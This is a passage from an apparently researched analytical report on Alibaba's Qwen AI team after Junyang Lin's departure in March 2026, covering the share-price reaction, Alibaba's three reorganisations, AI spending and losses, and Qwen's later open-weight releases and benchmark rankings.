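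ABC.AZ's figures leave more of the fall unexplained by the market. It reported that the Hang Seng had fallen by almost 3%, so Alibaba's 5.1% drop was about two points larger than expected if its beta was 1, and a little over one point larger if its beta was 1.3.

### The right beta and the right index

The lowest beta in the table, 0.79, is Google Finance's September figure for Alibaba's New York shares. Google Finance doesn't name the index it used. It was probably an American one, given the New York listing, and in that case 0.79 is a poor guide to how Alibaba moves with the Hang Seng. A beta of 1 or more is a better guess for a large internet company in an index that also includes banks and property firms.

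But technology shares fell less than the wider market on 4 March, whereas high-beta shares usually fall more. *Hang Seng Pares Gains at Close* (Husna, 2026) reported that the Hang Seng closed 2.0% lower, with financial, property and consumer companies leading the losses. The technology index lost about 1.0%, judging by the closing figures in RTHK's report of 3 March and its *HK stocks up as Beijing goes all in on AI* (2026). Comparing Alibaba with other technology companies would therefore leave more of its fall unexplained than comparing it with the Hang Seng.

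Subtracting that 1.0% from Reuters' 4% would be wrong, though, because the 1.0% is a closing figure and the 4% is from the afternoon. The Hang Seng's loss narrowed from 2.8% to 2.0% by the close, and Alibaba's probably narrowed too.

The New York price gives a rough idea of how far Alibaba's shares fell in Hong Kong. That evening, after Hong Kong had closed, Alibaba was trading at $135.40 before the New York market opened. That is equivalent to about HK$132 per Hong Kong share, 2% below the Hong Kong close on 3 March. Prices in the two cities rarely stay far apart for long, because traders can buy in one and sell in the other. If Alibaba closed in Hong Kong near HK$132, it fell about as much as the Hang Seng and one percentage point more than the technology index.

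This estimate could easily be off by a percentage point, because few people trade before the New York market opens and the Hong Kong dollar can move between 7.75 and 7.85 to the US dollar. The exchange rate alone could shift the result by about 0.6 points either way. Husna's list of the day's biggest losers slightly supports the estimate. It includes the railway company MTR, which fell 3.8%, but not Alibaba, a much bigger company that would probably be on it if its shares had closed 4% lower.

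### How the fall developed during the day

New York investors had almost five hours to react to Lin's post before their market closed on 3 March. Alibaba's closing price there was equivalent to about 2% below its Hong Kong close earlier that day, and this difference includes any further effect of the war.

Alibaba's shares fell by just over 2% when Hong Kong opened on 4 March, mostly catching up with their fall in New York. The Hang Seng opened 1.16% lower and the technology index 1.24% lower, according to Wallstreetcn's *The Hang Seng Index opened down 1.16%* (2026). Baidu and the chipmaker SMIC also fell by more than 2%, and the carmaker XPeng by nearly 3%, though none of them had just lost the head of its AI models.

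By the afternoon Alibaba's shares had fallen nearly two more percentage points, but the market had fallen almost as much. The gap between them had hardly grown since the opening, even though Bowen Yu's resignation was also becoming known and Tongyi Lab had called its emergency meeting. If investors had come to see the departures as a crisis during the day, Alibaba should have fallen further behind the market.

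Shares in MiniMax, a start-up whose open-weight models competed with Qwen, fell 9.6% that day, although a competitor might have gained from trouble at Alibaba. This suggests that investors were selling some AI shares for reasons unrelated to Lin. Such selling may have caused part of the fall in Alibaba's shares that the calculation leaves unexplained.

### Why one day proves so little

Reuters' "4 percent" could be rounded from anything between 3.5% and 4.5%. With a beta of 1.3, rounding alone could put the abnormal return anywhere from a loss of nearly 0.9 percentage points to a tiny gain.

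The larger difficulty is that Alibaba's share price moves for many reasons. Researchers usually treat an abnormal return as meaningful only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation, which measures how much the share's return normally varies after allowing for the market. A fall of 1.2 points would pass this test only if Alibaba's standard deviation was about 0.6 points or less.

The standard deviation was almost certainly higher than 0.6. On 20 February, with no resignation to explain it, Alibaba fell 4.9% while the Hang Seng fell 1.1%, according to Interactive Brokers (2026). If the standard deviation were 0.6, a gap that large would almost never happen. The comparison is a little unfair because 20 February was the first trading day after the Lunar New Year break and several days of news arrived at once, but Alibaba also moved far more than the market on other days in 2026.

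AASTOCKS reported a sharp fall in Alibaba's shares after its quarterly results in March. Securities Times' *钉钉换帅，阿里巴巴股价跌超5%* (2026) reported another fall in June, when Alibaba replaced the head of DingTalk, its workplace app. Tiger Brokers' *HK Opening Bell* described the reaction in August to a plan to sell $10 billion of new shares.

| Date in 2026 | News about Alibaba | Alibaba's shares | Market |
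|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Many orders through the Qwen app | −4.9% | Hang Seng −1.1% |
| 4 March, afternoon | Resignations of Lin and Yu | −4% | Hang Seng −2.8% |
| 20 March | Much lower profit than expected | −6.3% | Technology index −2.5% |
| 11 June, morning | New head of DingTalk | more than −5% | Technology index more than −2% |
| August, opening | Planned share sale | −8% | Hang Seng −0.9% |

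Something newsworthy happened on each of these five days, so they overstate how much the shares usually move. The comparison is still useful, because the fall on 4 March was the smallest of the five even though the market fell more that day than on the other four.

The DingTalk case is the closest comparison because it also involved a change of personnel. The day before, Alibaba's partnership committee had harshly criticised how DingTalk's managers ran their team, after a former employee published a long essay about working there. Alibaba then replaced the app's chief executive, Hang Chen, with Yusen Chen. The shares fell about three percentage points more than the technology index that morning. Securities Times mentioned both the replacement and the fall in its headline, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. ABC.AZ's report doesn't show that Lin's departure caused a fall either.

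Even a clear abnormal return would not measure Lin's value to the company. A ByteDance executive had valued Lin at $100 million at least, and the beta-of-1 calculation puts Alibaba's loss at $4 billion, 40 times that minimum. If the resignations did cause a loss of that size, investors were probably reacting to what the news suggested about Alibaba's management and AI plans, as well as to the loss of one researcher.

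### What commentators said

Market reporters barely mentioned Lin. Husna attributed the Hang Seng's fall on 4 March to the conflict in the Middle East, falling US stock futures and a second month of contraction in Chinese manufacturing. Reuters reported Alibaba's weaker performance alongside Lin's exit but did not say how much of it his exit caused.

The strongest reactions came from people who worked with the models. Wenting Zhao, a research scientist on the Qwen team, called Lin's exit "the end of an era". Yuchen Jin, chief technology officer of the AI infrastructure company Hyperbolic, credited Lin with connecting Qwen to developers around the world. Lahiri quoted both in an article headlined "Alibaba Shock" and ended it by reporting that the shares were down 0.14% in New York.

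Semafor's *Chinese tech firms struggle to keep pace in AI race* (2026) connected Lin's departure with a 42% fall in Baidu's quarterly profit and reported signs that China's AI push was running into obstacles. Such obstacles give investors a reason to worry about Chinese AI companies in general, and the effect of that worry on Alibaba's shares is hard to detect by comparing them with an index full of those companies.

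### Did the shares recover after the letter?

Eddie Wu's letter promising more resources for AI became public during Hong Kong trading hours on 5 March. The Hang Seng rose 1.7% early that day, helped by bargain hunters and the Chinese government's economic plans, but ended only 0.3% higher. The technology index fell 0.7%, even though Beijing had just announced a five-year plan to spread AI through industry.

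Alibaba's New York shares closed on 6 March about 3.5% below their 3 March price and had regained only 0.5% by midday on 9 March. The letter therefore did not produce a lasting rise, although continued worries about the war may have hidden a small benefit.

By 19 March the shares were back to about HK$132 in Hong Kong, 2% below their price before Lin's announcement. The technology index had risen 2.4% over the same period, so Alibaba was about 4.5 points behind. This gap is not necessarily better evidence of damage than the fall on 4 March, because random movements add up over time. Over 12 trading days they are typically about 3.5 times as large as on one day, so a 4.5-point gap is about as unremarkable as a 1.3-point gap on a single day. Alibaba had also regrouped its AI businesses in the meantime, and investors were waiting for its results.

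Those results hurt the shares far more. Alibaba reported a 67% fall in quarterly profit on its preferred measure, which leaves out certain costs, and lost around HK$160 billion of its market value in Hong Kong on 20 March. That is five times the loss that the beta-of-1 calculation leaves for the resignations to explain.

In the summer, the New York shares were still well below their 3 March price. They stood at $108.56 on 8 July, even after rising more than 10% that day, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Up Over 10%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026), and at $109.65 on 11 September. By then the weak profits and the planned share sale had given investors much more obvious reasons to value the company less.

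## How did Alibaba rebuild its AI organisation after March?

Alibaba reorganised its AI work three times between 16 March and 8 June 2026, in addition to creating the task force that Eddie Wu had announced in his letter. By the end, Wu himself was running the unit that makes the Qwen models. In September the company put Dayiheng Liu, who had spoken for the staff at the emergency meeting, in charge of the language models.

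Alibaba announced most of these changes, so they are better documented than the events of early March. Their effect on the researchers is much less clear, and most of what Chinese commentators wrote about it was interpretation.

| From | Who led the Qwen models | Who was above them |
|---|---|---|
| Before March | Junyang Lin | Jingren Zhou, as head of Tongyi Lab |
| 16 March | Jingren Zhou, temporarily | Eddie Wu, as head of Alibaba Token Hub |
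| 8 June | No named leader, though Liu ran the main language teams | Eddie Wu, as head of Token Foundry |
| September | Dayiheng Liu | Eddie Wu, as head of Token Foundry |

### March: one group for AI

Alibaba Token Hub (ATH) combined five units, which Caixin lists as Tongyi Lab, Qwen (the consumer business), Wukong, AI Innovation and the MaaS business line. Wukong makes AI tools for businesses, and MaaS ("model as a service") sells access to models over the internet.

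The group's goal was to create, deliver and apply tokens, according to *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* (Dou, 2026). Customers usually pay for a model by the token, so the name suggested that Alibaba wanted its research to lead to sales. ATH was to rank alongside e-commerce and cloud computing as one of the company's core businesses.

Tongyi Lab moved out of the cloud business and into ATH, the same group as the Qwen app. Wu had always outranked the heads of the lab and the app, but he now ran the group they both belonged to, so settling their disputes became part of his regular work. The cloud business, which had the computers, stayed outside ATH.

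Jingren Zhou kept his job as head of the lab. He still ran one of the new group's five units and was also filling in for Lin. 钛媒体's *林俊旸出走三个月后，阿里用Token Foundry结束了英雄时代* dates the start of his decline to this point because he was missing from the group's core leadership, but that is a stretch given his responsibilities.

### April: separating models from the cloud

On 8 April Wu turned Tongyi Lab into a full business unit, the Tongyi large model business unit, with Jingren Zhou at its head. CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) reports that he also set up a technology committee for the whole group. Wu chaired it, and its core members had separate responsibilities:

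- Jingren Zhou, as chief AI architect, was responsible for the models.
- Feifei Li, the new chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, was responsible for cloud technology and AI infrastructure.
- Zeming Wu, the group's chief technology officer, was responsible for AI-related technology platforms.

Feifei Li joined Alibaba in 2018 and is not the Stanford professor of the same name. The committee had the same members as the March task force, plus Li, so it looks like a permanent version of that task force.

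This was probably the most important change for the dispute over compute. Jingren Zhou, who had been on both sides of it in March, could now argue for the lab alone, while Li looked after the cloud and Wu could decide between them. But Zhou no longer had direct authority over the cloud's technology, which was a disadvantage for the lab. Alibaba has not published how it divided its chips after April, so it is unclear whether Qwen's researchers got any more.

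Alibaba's shares rose 6.75% in Hong Kong that day, to HK$126.50. CnTechPost attributes the rise to the reorganisation but doesn't compare it with the rest of the market, so it is no better evidence of investors' reaction than the fall in March was.

### June: Token Foundry

On 8 June, two months after creating the new business unit, Alibaba merged it with the Future Life Lab, a research group from its shopping business, to form Token Foundry. Wu ran Token Foundry directly. It was part of ATH, at the same level as the units for the Qwen app and Wukong, according to 字母榜's *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026).

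The Future Life Lab had become important because of two models it launched in April. HappyHorse generates video and quickly reached the top of Artificial Analysis's video ranking, and HappyOyster lets users build and explore digital worlds in real time. Bo Zheng, chief scientist of Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, oversaw the lab. Di Zhang ran it day to day, according to *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026). Zhang had led work on Kling, a video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and returned to Alibaba in November 2025.

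Tongyi already had the Wan video models, so Token Foundry probably began with two groups making video models. The March plan was meant to remove this kind of duplication. Nobody seems to have reported whether Alibaba has since merged the two groups.

Jingren Zhou was no longer in charge of the models. He became Alibaba's chief scientist and was to set up an AI Future Research Institute for long-term work. 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026) describes the post as the highest academic title in Alibaba's technical ranks and a recognition of his contribution.

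He still lost power. He had become an Alibaba partner in late 2025, partly because his lab had kept Qwen among the leading models, according to LatePost's reporting in *周靖人走下主舞台*, a September column on DoNews. About six months later, he no longer managed the people who made those models. He had presented seven new releases at Alibaba Cloud's Apsara conference in 2025, but he wasn't on the list of speakers in 2026. However, he spoke at a conference in Shanghai on 10 September as Alibaba's chief scientist.

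The new institute could still matter if Alibaba gives it enough researchers and chips, but its size and budget don't seem to be public.

### Who is Dayiheng Liu?

Liu comes from Zigong in Sichuan and took his first degree and doctorate at Sichuan University. He became known in 2019 through Google's Natural Questions competition, in which systems answer questions on any subject that people had typed into Google, by finding the relevant sentence in a full Wikipedia page.

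According to 凤凰网, his team's system, RikiNet, had two main parts. The first compared distant passages and filtered out irrelevant ones. The second predicted where the short answer was, then which paragraph contained it, and finally what type of answer the question needed. RikiNet took first place when the team submitted it and stayed there for three months.

Huawei then hired him through its "Genius Youth" scheme. He was one of five recruits nationwide that year in the top tier, which paid up to 2 million yuan a year. In 2021 he moved to Alibaba's DAMO Academy, where he worked on Qwen from its early days. According to DoNews, he has published more than 50 papers and contributed to the Qwen, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 reports.

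凤凰网 credits him with leading the development of every Qwen language model up to Qwen3.5. That overstates his role, because Chang Zhou and then Lin were in charge of the project in those years. It is more credible that he led pre-training for a long time, which fits LatePost's account of his job in March.

Liu had rarely appeared in public, unlike Lin, who wrote often on social media and was Qwen's best-known public face. By early June, Liu had spoken at an Alibaba Cloud summit, and on 22 September, as Qwen's new head, he presented its plans at the Apsara conference. Two employees told Osawa about his appointment, and the conference programme also listed his new title.

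Alibaba had gone more than six months without a permanent leader for its best-known models. Because it chose Liu, it didn't have to teach an outsider how Qwen worked.

### Did Alibaba carry out the March plan?

For its language models, Alibaba seems to have done roughly the opposite of the plan, which would have put pre-training and post-training in separate units. Both ended up under Liu, together with coding.

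This arrangement began as an emergency measure in March, when Liu was only acting head of post-training and coding. In June the 钛媒体 column said he was in charge of all three, without suggesting this was temporary, and 凤凰网 said the same in September. By then the arrangement had lasted through three reorganisations, so it was probably a deliberate choice and not only the result of a shortage of managers. Alibaba has not published an organisation chart that would confirm it.

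The main uncertainty is the role of Hao Zhou, who was still head of post-training in late November. The simplest explanation is that he runs that team and reports to Liu, as Yu once reported to Lin, but no published account confirms this. If he reports to Wu instead, the two stages of training have separate leaders after all.

The new structure differs from Lin's in other ways:

| Work | Under Lin | By September 2026 |
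|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, post-training and coding | Lin | Liu |
| Generating images and speech | Partly Lin, partly other Tongyi teams | In Token Foundry, but it is unclear who leads them |
| Generating video | Other Tongyi teams | Token Foundry, including Zheng's group |
| Infrastructure | Lin had his own team from mid-2025 | Li for the cloud, and unclear for Qwen's own team |

Liu's title covers only the language models, but his talk in September also included plans for image, speech, music and video models. He may have wider responsibilities, or he may have been speaking for all of Token Foundry.

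It is also unclear how much of Lin's arrangement for infrastructure survived. 凤凰网 lists infrastructure among the functions the March plan would have separated. 字母榜 argues that Token Foundry put models, infrastructure and products under one command. But Alibaba's data centres and cloud software stayed in the cloud business, so this is true only in that Wu oversees all three.

So the outcome is closer to Lin's model than to the functional split, at least where Lin's case was strongest. Researchers who find a gap in the pre-training data during post-training can again raise it with one manager. But Lin had wanted the Qwen team itself to control as much of the work as possible, while Alibaba brought the different kinds of model together one level higher, under its chief executive.

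Lin didn't necessarily win the argument. Alibaba may have kept the three teams together because Liu was the only senior person left who knew all of them, which is close to how 凤凰网 explains his appointment. It may also have changed its mind about the plan for reasons unrelated to Lin. The company has never publicly explained what happened to the plan.

### Focus or instability?

Alibaba presented the changes as a way to concentrate on its most important business. It told Dou that ATH and Token Foundry would help its models, apps and sales of model access strengthen one another. The headline of 新浪网's *阿里AI架构大调整 内部人士：让AI业务更聚焦* (2026) also cites an insider as saying the changes would make the AI business more focused.

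The order of the changes supports this, because none reversed the one before and each brought more of the work closer to Wu. By June the researchers worked for the one executive who could overrule the cloud business, the shopping business and the app. The DoNews column also argues that losing any one leader should now do less damage than Lin's exit did, because Wu controls strategy and resources, Jingren Zhou looks after long-term research, and Liu develops the models.

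Critics saw the same events as a power struggle. The 钛媒体 columnist wrote that three reorganisations in 90 days had shifted authority to the chief executive, pushed research towards commerce and sidelined "technical idealists". Another column on DoNews, *阿里还需要周靖人吗？*, asked in June whether Jingren Zhou's three new roles in three months were a demotion presented as a promotion. This column is less reliable about the team, because it claims that nearly half of Qwen's technical team left overnight in March, far more than any other evidence suggests.

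Neither critic had much direct evidence of harm, but such frequent changes must have done some. Researchers at Tongyi belonged to a laboratory in early March, a business unit in April and Token Foundry in June, and the head of post-training also changed. Each change raises questions about who approves an experiment or a new hire, and even Alibaba's employees told Osawa that the leadership became clearer only when Liu was appointed.

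Concentrating power in Wu helps when researchers need chips from another part of Alibaba, but routine decisions may have to wait for him. He runs a company with a huge shopping business, and he had now also taken on ATH, Token Foundry and the technology committee. Giving Liu clear authority over the language models reduced the risk of delays.

The reorganisation looks more like a consistent plan carried out in a hurry than a change of mind. The critics' best evidence is the lack of a permanent leader until September, because Alibaba had known since March that it needed one.

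### What AI earned and cost in 2026

Alibaba's results show why Wu gave AI so much attention. Revenue from AI-related products was 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dou. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reports 17.9 billion yuan for the third quarter. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because by August Alibaba's accounts combined its cloud business with its chip company, T-Head.

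The growth in AI revenue began well before Lin left, so it is not evidence that the reorganisation worked. The third quarter of 2026 was the thirteenth in a row in which AI revenue at least doubled year on year. Besides Qwen, much of the revenue comes from customers who rent computing capacity for their own models.

From August, Alibaba reported its model laboratories together with the Qwen app and QwenWork, an AI product for offices, as "AI labs and applications". The latest results, in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), show that this business took in 4.4 billion yuan in the third quarter and lost 10.5 billion before interest, tax and certain other costs. It spent about 3.4 yuan for every yuan of revenue. Alibaba blamed the larger loss on investment in AI capabilities and the rising cost of running the Qwen app, but didn't say how much went to each.

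The figures below come from 饶, TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026), Alibaba (2026) and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Alibaba*. Capital spending is money spent on long-term assets such as data centres and chips. Free cash flow is roughly the cash the business generates minus that spending. The second-quarter cash flow is calculated from the half-year total.

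| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in cloud revenue on a year earlier | 45% | 53% |
| Loss from AI labs and applications | 13.9 billion yuan | 10.5 billion yuan |
| Capital spending | 67.8 billion yuan | 50.5 billion yuan |
| Growth in capital spending on a year earlier | 75% | 60% |
| Free cash flow | −44.6 billion yuan | −34.5 billion yuan |

Alibaba had spent 118 billion yuan on capital projects in six months, equal to almost a third of the 380 billion it had promised for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Some of that may have gone to other projects, although Alibaba attributed the increase in spending mainly to computing capacity and more expensive chip components. The cloud business's profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the third quarter did not cover the loss from AI labs and applications. The shopping business made a profit of 38.9 billion,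 and Alibaba still relied on it to pay for AI.

The company can afford this for some time. It had 488 billion yuan in cash and similar assets at the end of September and had raised HK$80 billion from its share sale in August. But the losses put more pressure on Qwen to earn money, even if the research team has no formal sales target.

Alibaba does not appear to have changed Qwen's leadership or its place in the company again between September and early December. But Wu said in November that changes in countries' policies on computing power, including new export controls, might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment. He still expected spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive later in 2028. Wu is now directly responsible for both Qwen's researchers and the Qwen app, which will have to share fewer chips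 than they expected if Alibaba builds less.

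## Did Qwen become weaker or less open, as developers feared?

Qwen did not become clearly weaker in the nine months after Junyang Lin left, and its small models improved a lot. Its openness is harder to judge because Alibaba published the weights of its largest model for the first time in August 2026, but kept the next flagship closed in November.

### What people feared in March

On the day of Lin's announcement, Willison hoped that Qwen3.5 would not be "Qwen's swan song". He thought it would be "a real tragedy" if the team disbanded, because it kept getting good results out of smaller and smaller models. Chujie Zheng, a member of the team, posted "Qwen is nothing without its people". Yuchen Jin of Hyperbolic recalled Lin and his colleagues still being online at 6 a.m. Beijing time to help his company launch one of their models.

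An unnamed investor told 36Kr that if the group left, Qwen could fall behind by "at least six months to a year" while Alibaba rebuilt the team, according to KrASIA. The newsletter Recode China AI did not expect Alibaba to close its models immediately, but thought it would "almost certainly invest less in open-source efforts". Its main hope was DeepSeek, because weaker Chinese labs would struggle to sell closed models as long as DeepSeek gave good ones away.

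The team did not disband, and most of the researchers apparently stayed, so the slogan about Qwen's people was never fully tested. The two forecasts are easier to check against what Alibaba released.

### Releases before and after Lin left

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | not public | No |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6 to 235 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
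| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | over 1 trillion | No |
| February and March 2026 | Qwen3.5 | 0.8 to 397 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| *4 March 2026* | *Lin announces his departure* | | |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | not public | No |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6 | 27 and 35 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | not public | No |
| June 2026 | Qwen3.7-Plus | not public | No |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes, text only, Alibaba's own licence |
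| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | Yes, Alibaba's own licence |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, updated version | not public | No |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | No |
| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 |

These dates don't show the delay the investor mentioned. Qwen3.5 came out a little over nine and a half months after Qwen3. At that pace, the next generation would have arrived in early December 2026, and a delay of six months to a year would have pushed it to roughly the second half of 2027. Qwen4-Max came out on 16 November 2026.

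This doesn't prove the investor wrong, since the forecast depended on the whole group leaving. Version numbers are also a loose measure of progress, because a company can call any model a new generation.

### Closed flagships are older than the crisis

Alibaba began its Max line in January 2025 and at first only sold access to those models, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Lin led the team for more than a year of that period. In late January 2026, five weeks before he left, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Alibaba was also withholding the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

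Qwen3.5 was unusual because Alibaba considered its open flagship equal to the closed Qwen3-Max, so for a short time anyone could download a model about as good as the company's best.

That ended in the spring. The open Qwen3.6 models were less than a tenth the size of the Qwen3.5 flagship, and Alibaba kept closed the three stronger models it released between April and June. Qwen3.7-Max scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while the open Qwen3.6-27B scored 38, according to the cloud company Qubrid. Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese labs competed for the lead among open models. Recode China AI's prediction looked right for about five months.

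Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest and best open-weight model yet. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days and published its weights on 12 August. The model was six times the size of the Qwen3.5 flagship. The timing suggests that competition pushed Alibaba to stay open, as Recode China AI had hoped, although the pressure seems to have come from Moonshot rather than DeepSeek.

The free version could handle only text and did not support the full context of a million tokens, while paying customers could also give the model images and video. Alibaba had not published a technical report at launch, but Qwen3.5, released in Lin's time, had also come out without one.

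The licence was stricter too. A company that sells access to models, or a coding assistant built on Qwen3.8-Max, needs Alibaba's permission once its revenue passes $50 million a year. That gives Alibaba some control over competing cloud companies, which can sell Alibaba's Apache 2.0 models without paying. Alibaba had used its own licence for the largest Qwen2.5 model in 2024, but every Qwen3.5 model was released under Apache 2.0.

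Alibaba kept the Max line open for about a month. It released an updated Qwen3.8-Max in September, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists the model's weights as unavailable. In November, the company kept its new flagship closed too, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* (2026) reports that Alibaba promised to publish only the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days earlier, so competition from a strong open model was not enough to make Alibaba open its flagship this time.

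Alibaba most likely withheld the weights of its best model for commercial reasons. Eddie Wu told investors in May that demand for paid access through Alibaba's model platform had grown more than tenfold in six months, 字母榜 reported. Management expected AI models and applications to reach annualised revenue of 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year. Releasing the best model's weights for free would have made the year-end target harder to reach.

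Alibaba published the first open Qwen4 model on 4 December. 第一财经's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that anyone may use it commercially under Apache 2.0. The company has roughly returned to its late-2025 policy of keeping its flagship closed and releasing smaller models for free. The clearest loss is in the larger models. Qwen3.5 included models with 122 billion and 397 billion parameters under Apache 2.0, and Alibaba has not since released a model as large on such permissive terms.

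There is also some evidence that Alibaba put less effort into open models overall. Recode China AI counted nearly 400 open Qwen models in January, about 29 months after the first release, or almost 14 a month. By late September, Alibaba's total was more than 460, according to 凤凰网, an increase of roughly eight a month since January. These averages are rough because the totals count many variants of the same model and Alibaba sometimes released dozens at once. Still, the slowdown is consistent with what Recode China AI predicted.

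### How Qwen ranked against its rivals

Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its Intelligence Index several times, so scores in the table below are comparable only within a row. For example, Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 in June, according to a copy of the ranking in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), but 47 on the version in use in August.

| Date in 2026 | Leading Qwen model with a score | Score | Strongest Chinese competitor | Score |
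|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Qwen3.5 flagship | 45 | GLM-5 | 50 |
| 7 June | Qwen3.7-Max | 56.6 | MiniMax M3 | 54.7 |
| August | Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | Kimi K3 | 60 |
| Early December | Qwen3.8-Max, September version | 34 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 to 47 |

Qwen's best period came after Lin left. In June, Qwen3.7-Max ranked sixth in the world and first among Chinese models, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked 13th. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top three places, led by Claude Opus 4.8 with a score of 61.4. Qwen3.7-Max was also the highest-ranked Chinese model on the voting site Arena.

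Part of this lead came from comparing a closed model with open ones. Alibaba's best entry in February was a model anyone could download, while its best in June was available only to paying customers. The comparison is a fair measure of the team's skill, but not of what developers could get for free.

Qwen3.8-Max started in fifth place in August, behind Kimi K3 and three closed models and one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 passed it on 14 August with a score of 60, and by late September Qwen3.8-Max had dropped to seventh.

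But it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's agentic index, which focuses on tasks that take many steps. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* helps explain the difference. On a test of office work, the model took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. The extra work raised its score by 468 points, enough to pass Kimi K3.

It was an expensive way to improve, because the test sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds about the same amount of text, the total the model has to read over n steps is proportional to:

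n(n + 1) ÷ 2

That gives 105 units of text for 14 steps and 2,080 for 64, about 20 times as much, whereas the measured increase was 15 times. Across the whole Intelligence Index, an average task cost $1.14 with Qwen3.8-Max, $0.53 with its predecessor and $0.86 with Kimi K3.

The general index also covers factual reliability, where Qwen3.8-Max got worse. When it didn't know an answer, it made one up 40% of the time, compared with 23% for Qwen3.7-Max. Both did far better than the Qwen3.5 flagship, whose rate was 88% in February. If Artificial Analysis has not changed how it calculates this rate, the team largely fixed Qwen's worst known fault within three months of Lin's departure, then lost some of the gain.

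By December, Qwen had fallen behind the leaders again. The table's score of 34 is for a model that Alibaba had already replaced, so it exaggerates the gap. But even in Alibaba's own figures, Qwen4-Max came first on only four of 16 tests, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on each of the other 12.

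Qwen4-Max beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a programming test, by 75.7 to 74.2, but trailed Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 48.5 to 67.2. Its clearest improvement was in average cost, which fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 on Alibaba's internal test of office tasks.

On 3 December, Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among models that anyone can download, with 337 points on a separate index designed for comparisons over time. Amazon's Ergo had 323 points, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Qwen4-Max was not eligible for the open ranking because Alibaba had not published its weights.

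### Small models kept improving

Willison had worried most about the small models, but by August he no longer had reason to. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) called the new 27-billion-parameter model "truly astonishing". It scored one point below Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). The developers of the coding agent Cline said it was the first model with frontier-level ability to run on a user's own computer.

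Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor with the same number of parameters, scored 14 points lower. Qubrid compared the files that describe the two models, found essentially the same design with the same 64 layers, and concluded that post-training produced the whole gain. The files can't establish that, because they describe a network's structure and not the data it learned from. More pre-training could also have helped.

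The small model has since looked less impressive on harder tests. In August it scored 52 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 58. On the version of the index in use in early December, it scored 20 and the September update of Qwen3.8-Max scored 34. Small models may do well on tests that have become familiar and fall behind on new ones, although the update probably also improved the larger model a little.

The first open Qwen4 model is better still. It scored 25, the highest of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). It was one point behind Mistral's much larger Large 4. The Qwen model activates only 3 billion parameters for each token and can run in 18 gigabytes of memory. Some developers had hoped Qwen would first release a 27-billion-parameter version, which its new head, Dayiheng Liu, had named as the priority in September.

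Developers who mainly wanted good free models to run on their own machines therefore had little to complain about, but those who wanted to run a top model on their own servers were better off with Kimi.

### Three billion downloads

In September, Liu said people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times and made more than 300,000 derivative models. In February, Alibaba's figures were 1 billion downloads and 200,000 derivatives.

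The second figure is probably the better measure of developers' interest, because somebody usually has to decide to train and publish a derivative. Growth of 50% is still healthy.

Both figures are running totals, however, so they would not have fallen even if everyone had stopped using Qwen in March. They also include older models, and many developers still build on Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 because their software already works with them. A better test would be Qwen's share of new derivatives, which was 69% in February.

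凤凰网 also credits Qwen3.8-27B with taking the Qwen family's downloads past those of DeepSeek and Llama within two months. This can't be right, because the model was less than six weeks old at the time and Qwen had overtaken Llama a year earlier.

### Would Qwen have done better with Lin?

Nobody can observe what Qwen would have released if Lin had stayed. The usual way around this problem is to use competitors as a stand-in, a method called difference in differences. Its estimate of the effect of an event is:

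effect = (Qwen after − Qwen before) − (competitor after − competitor before)

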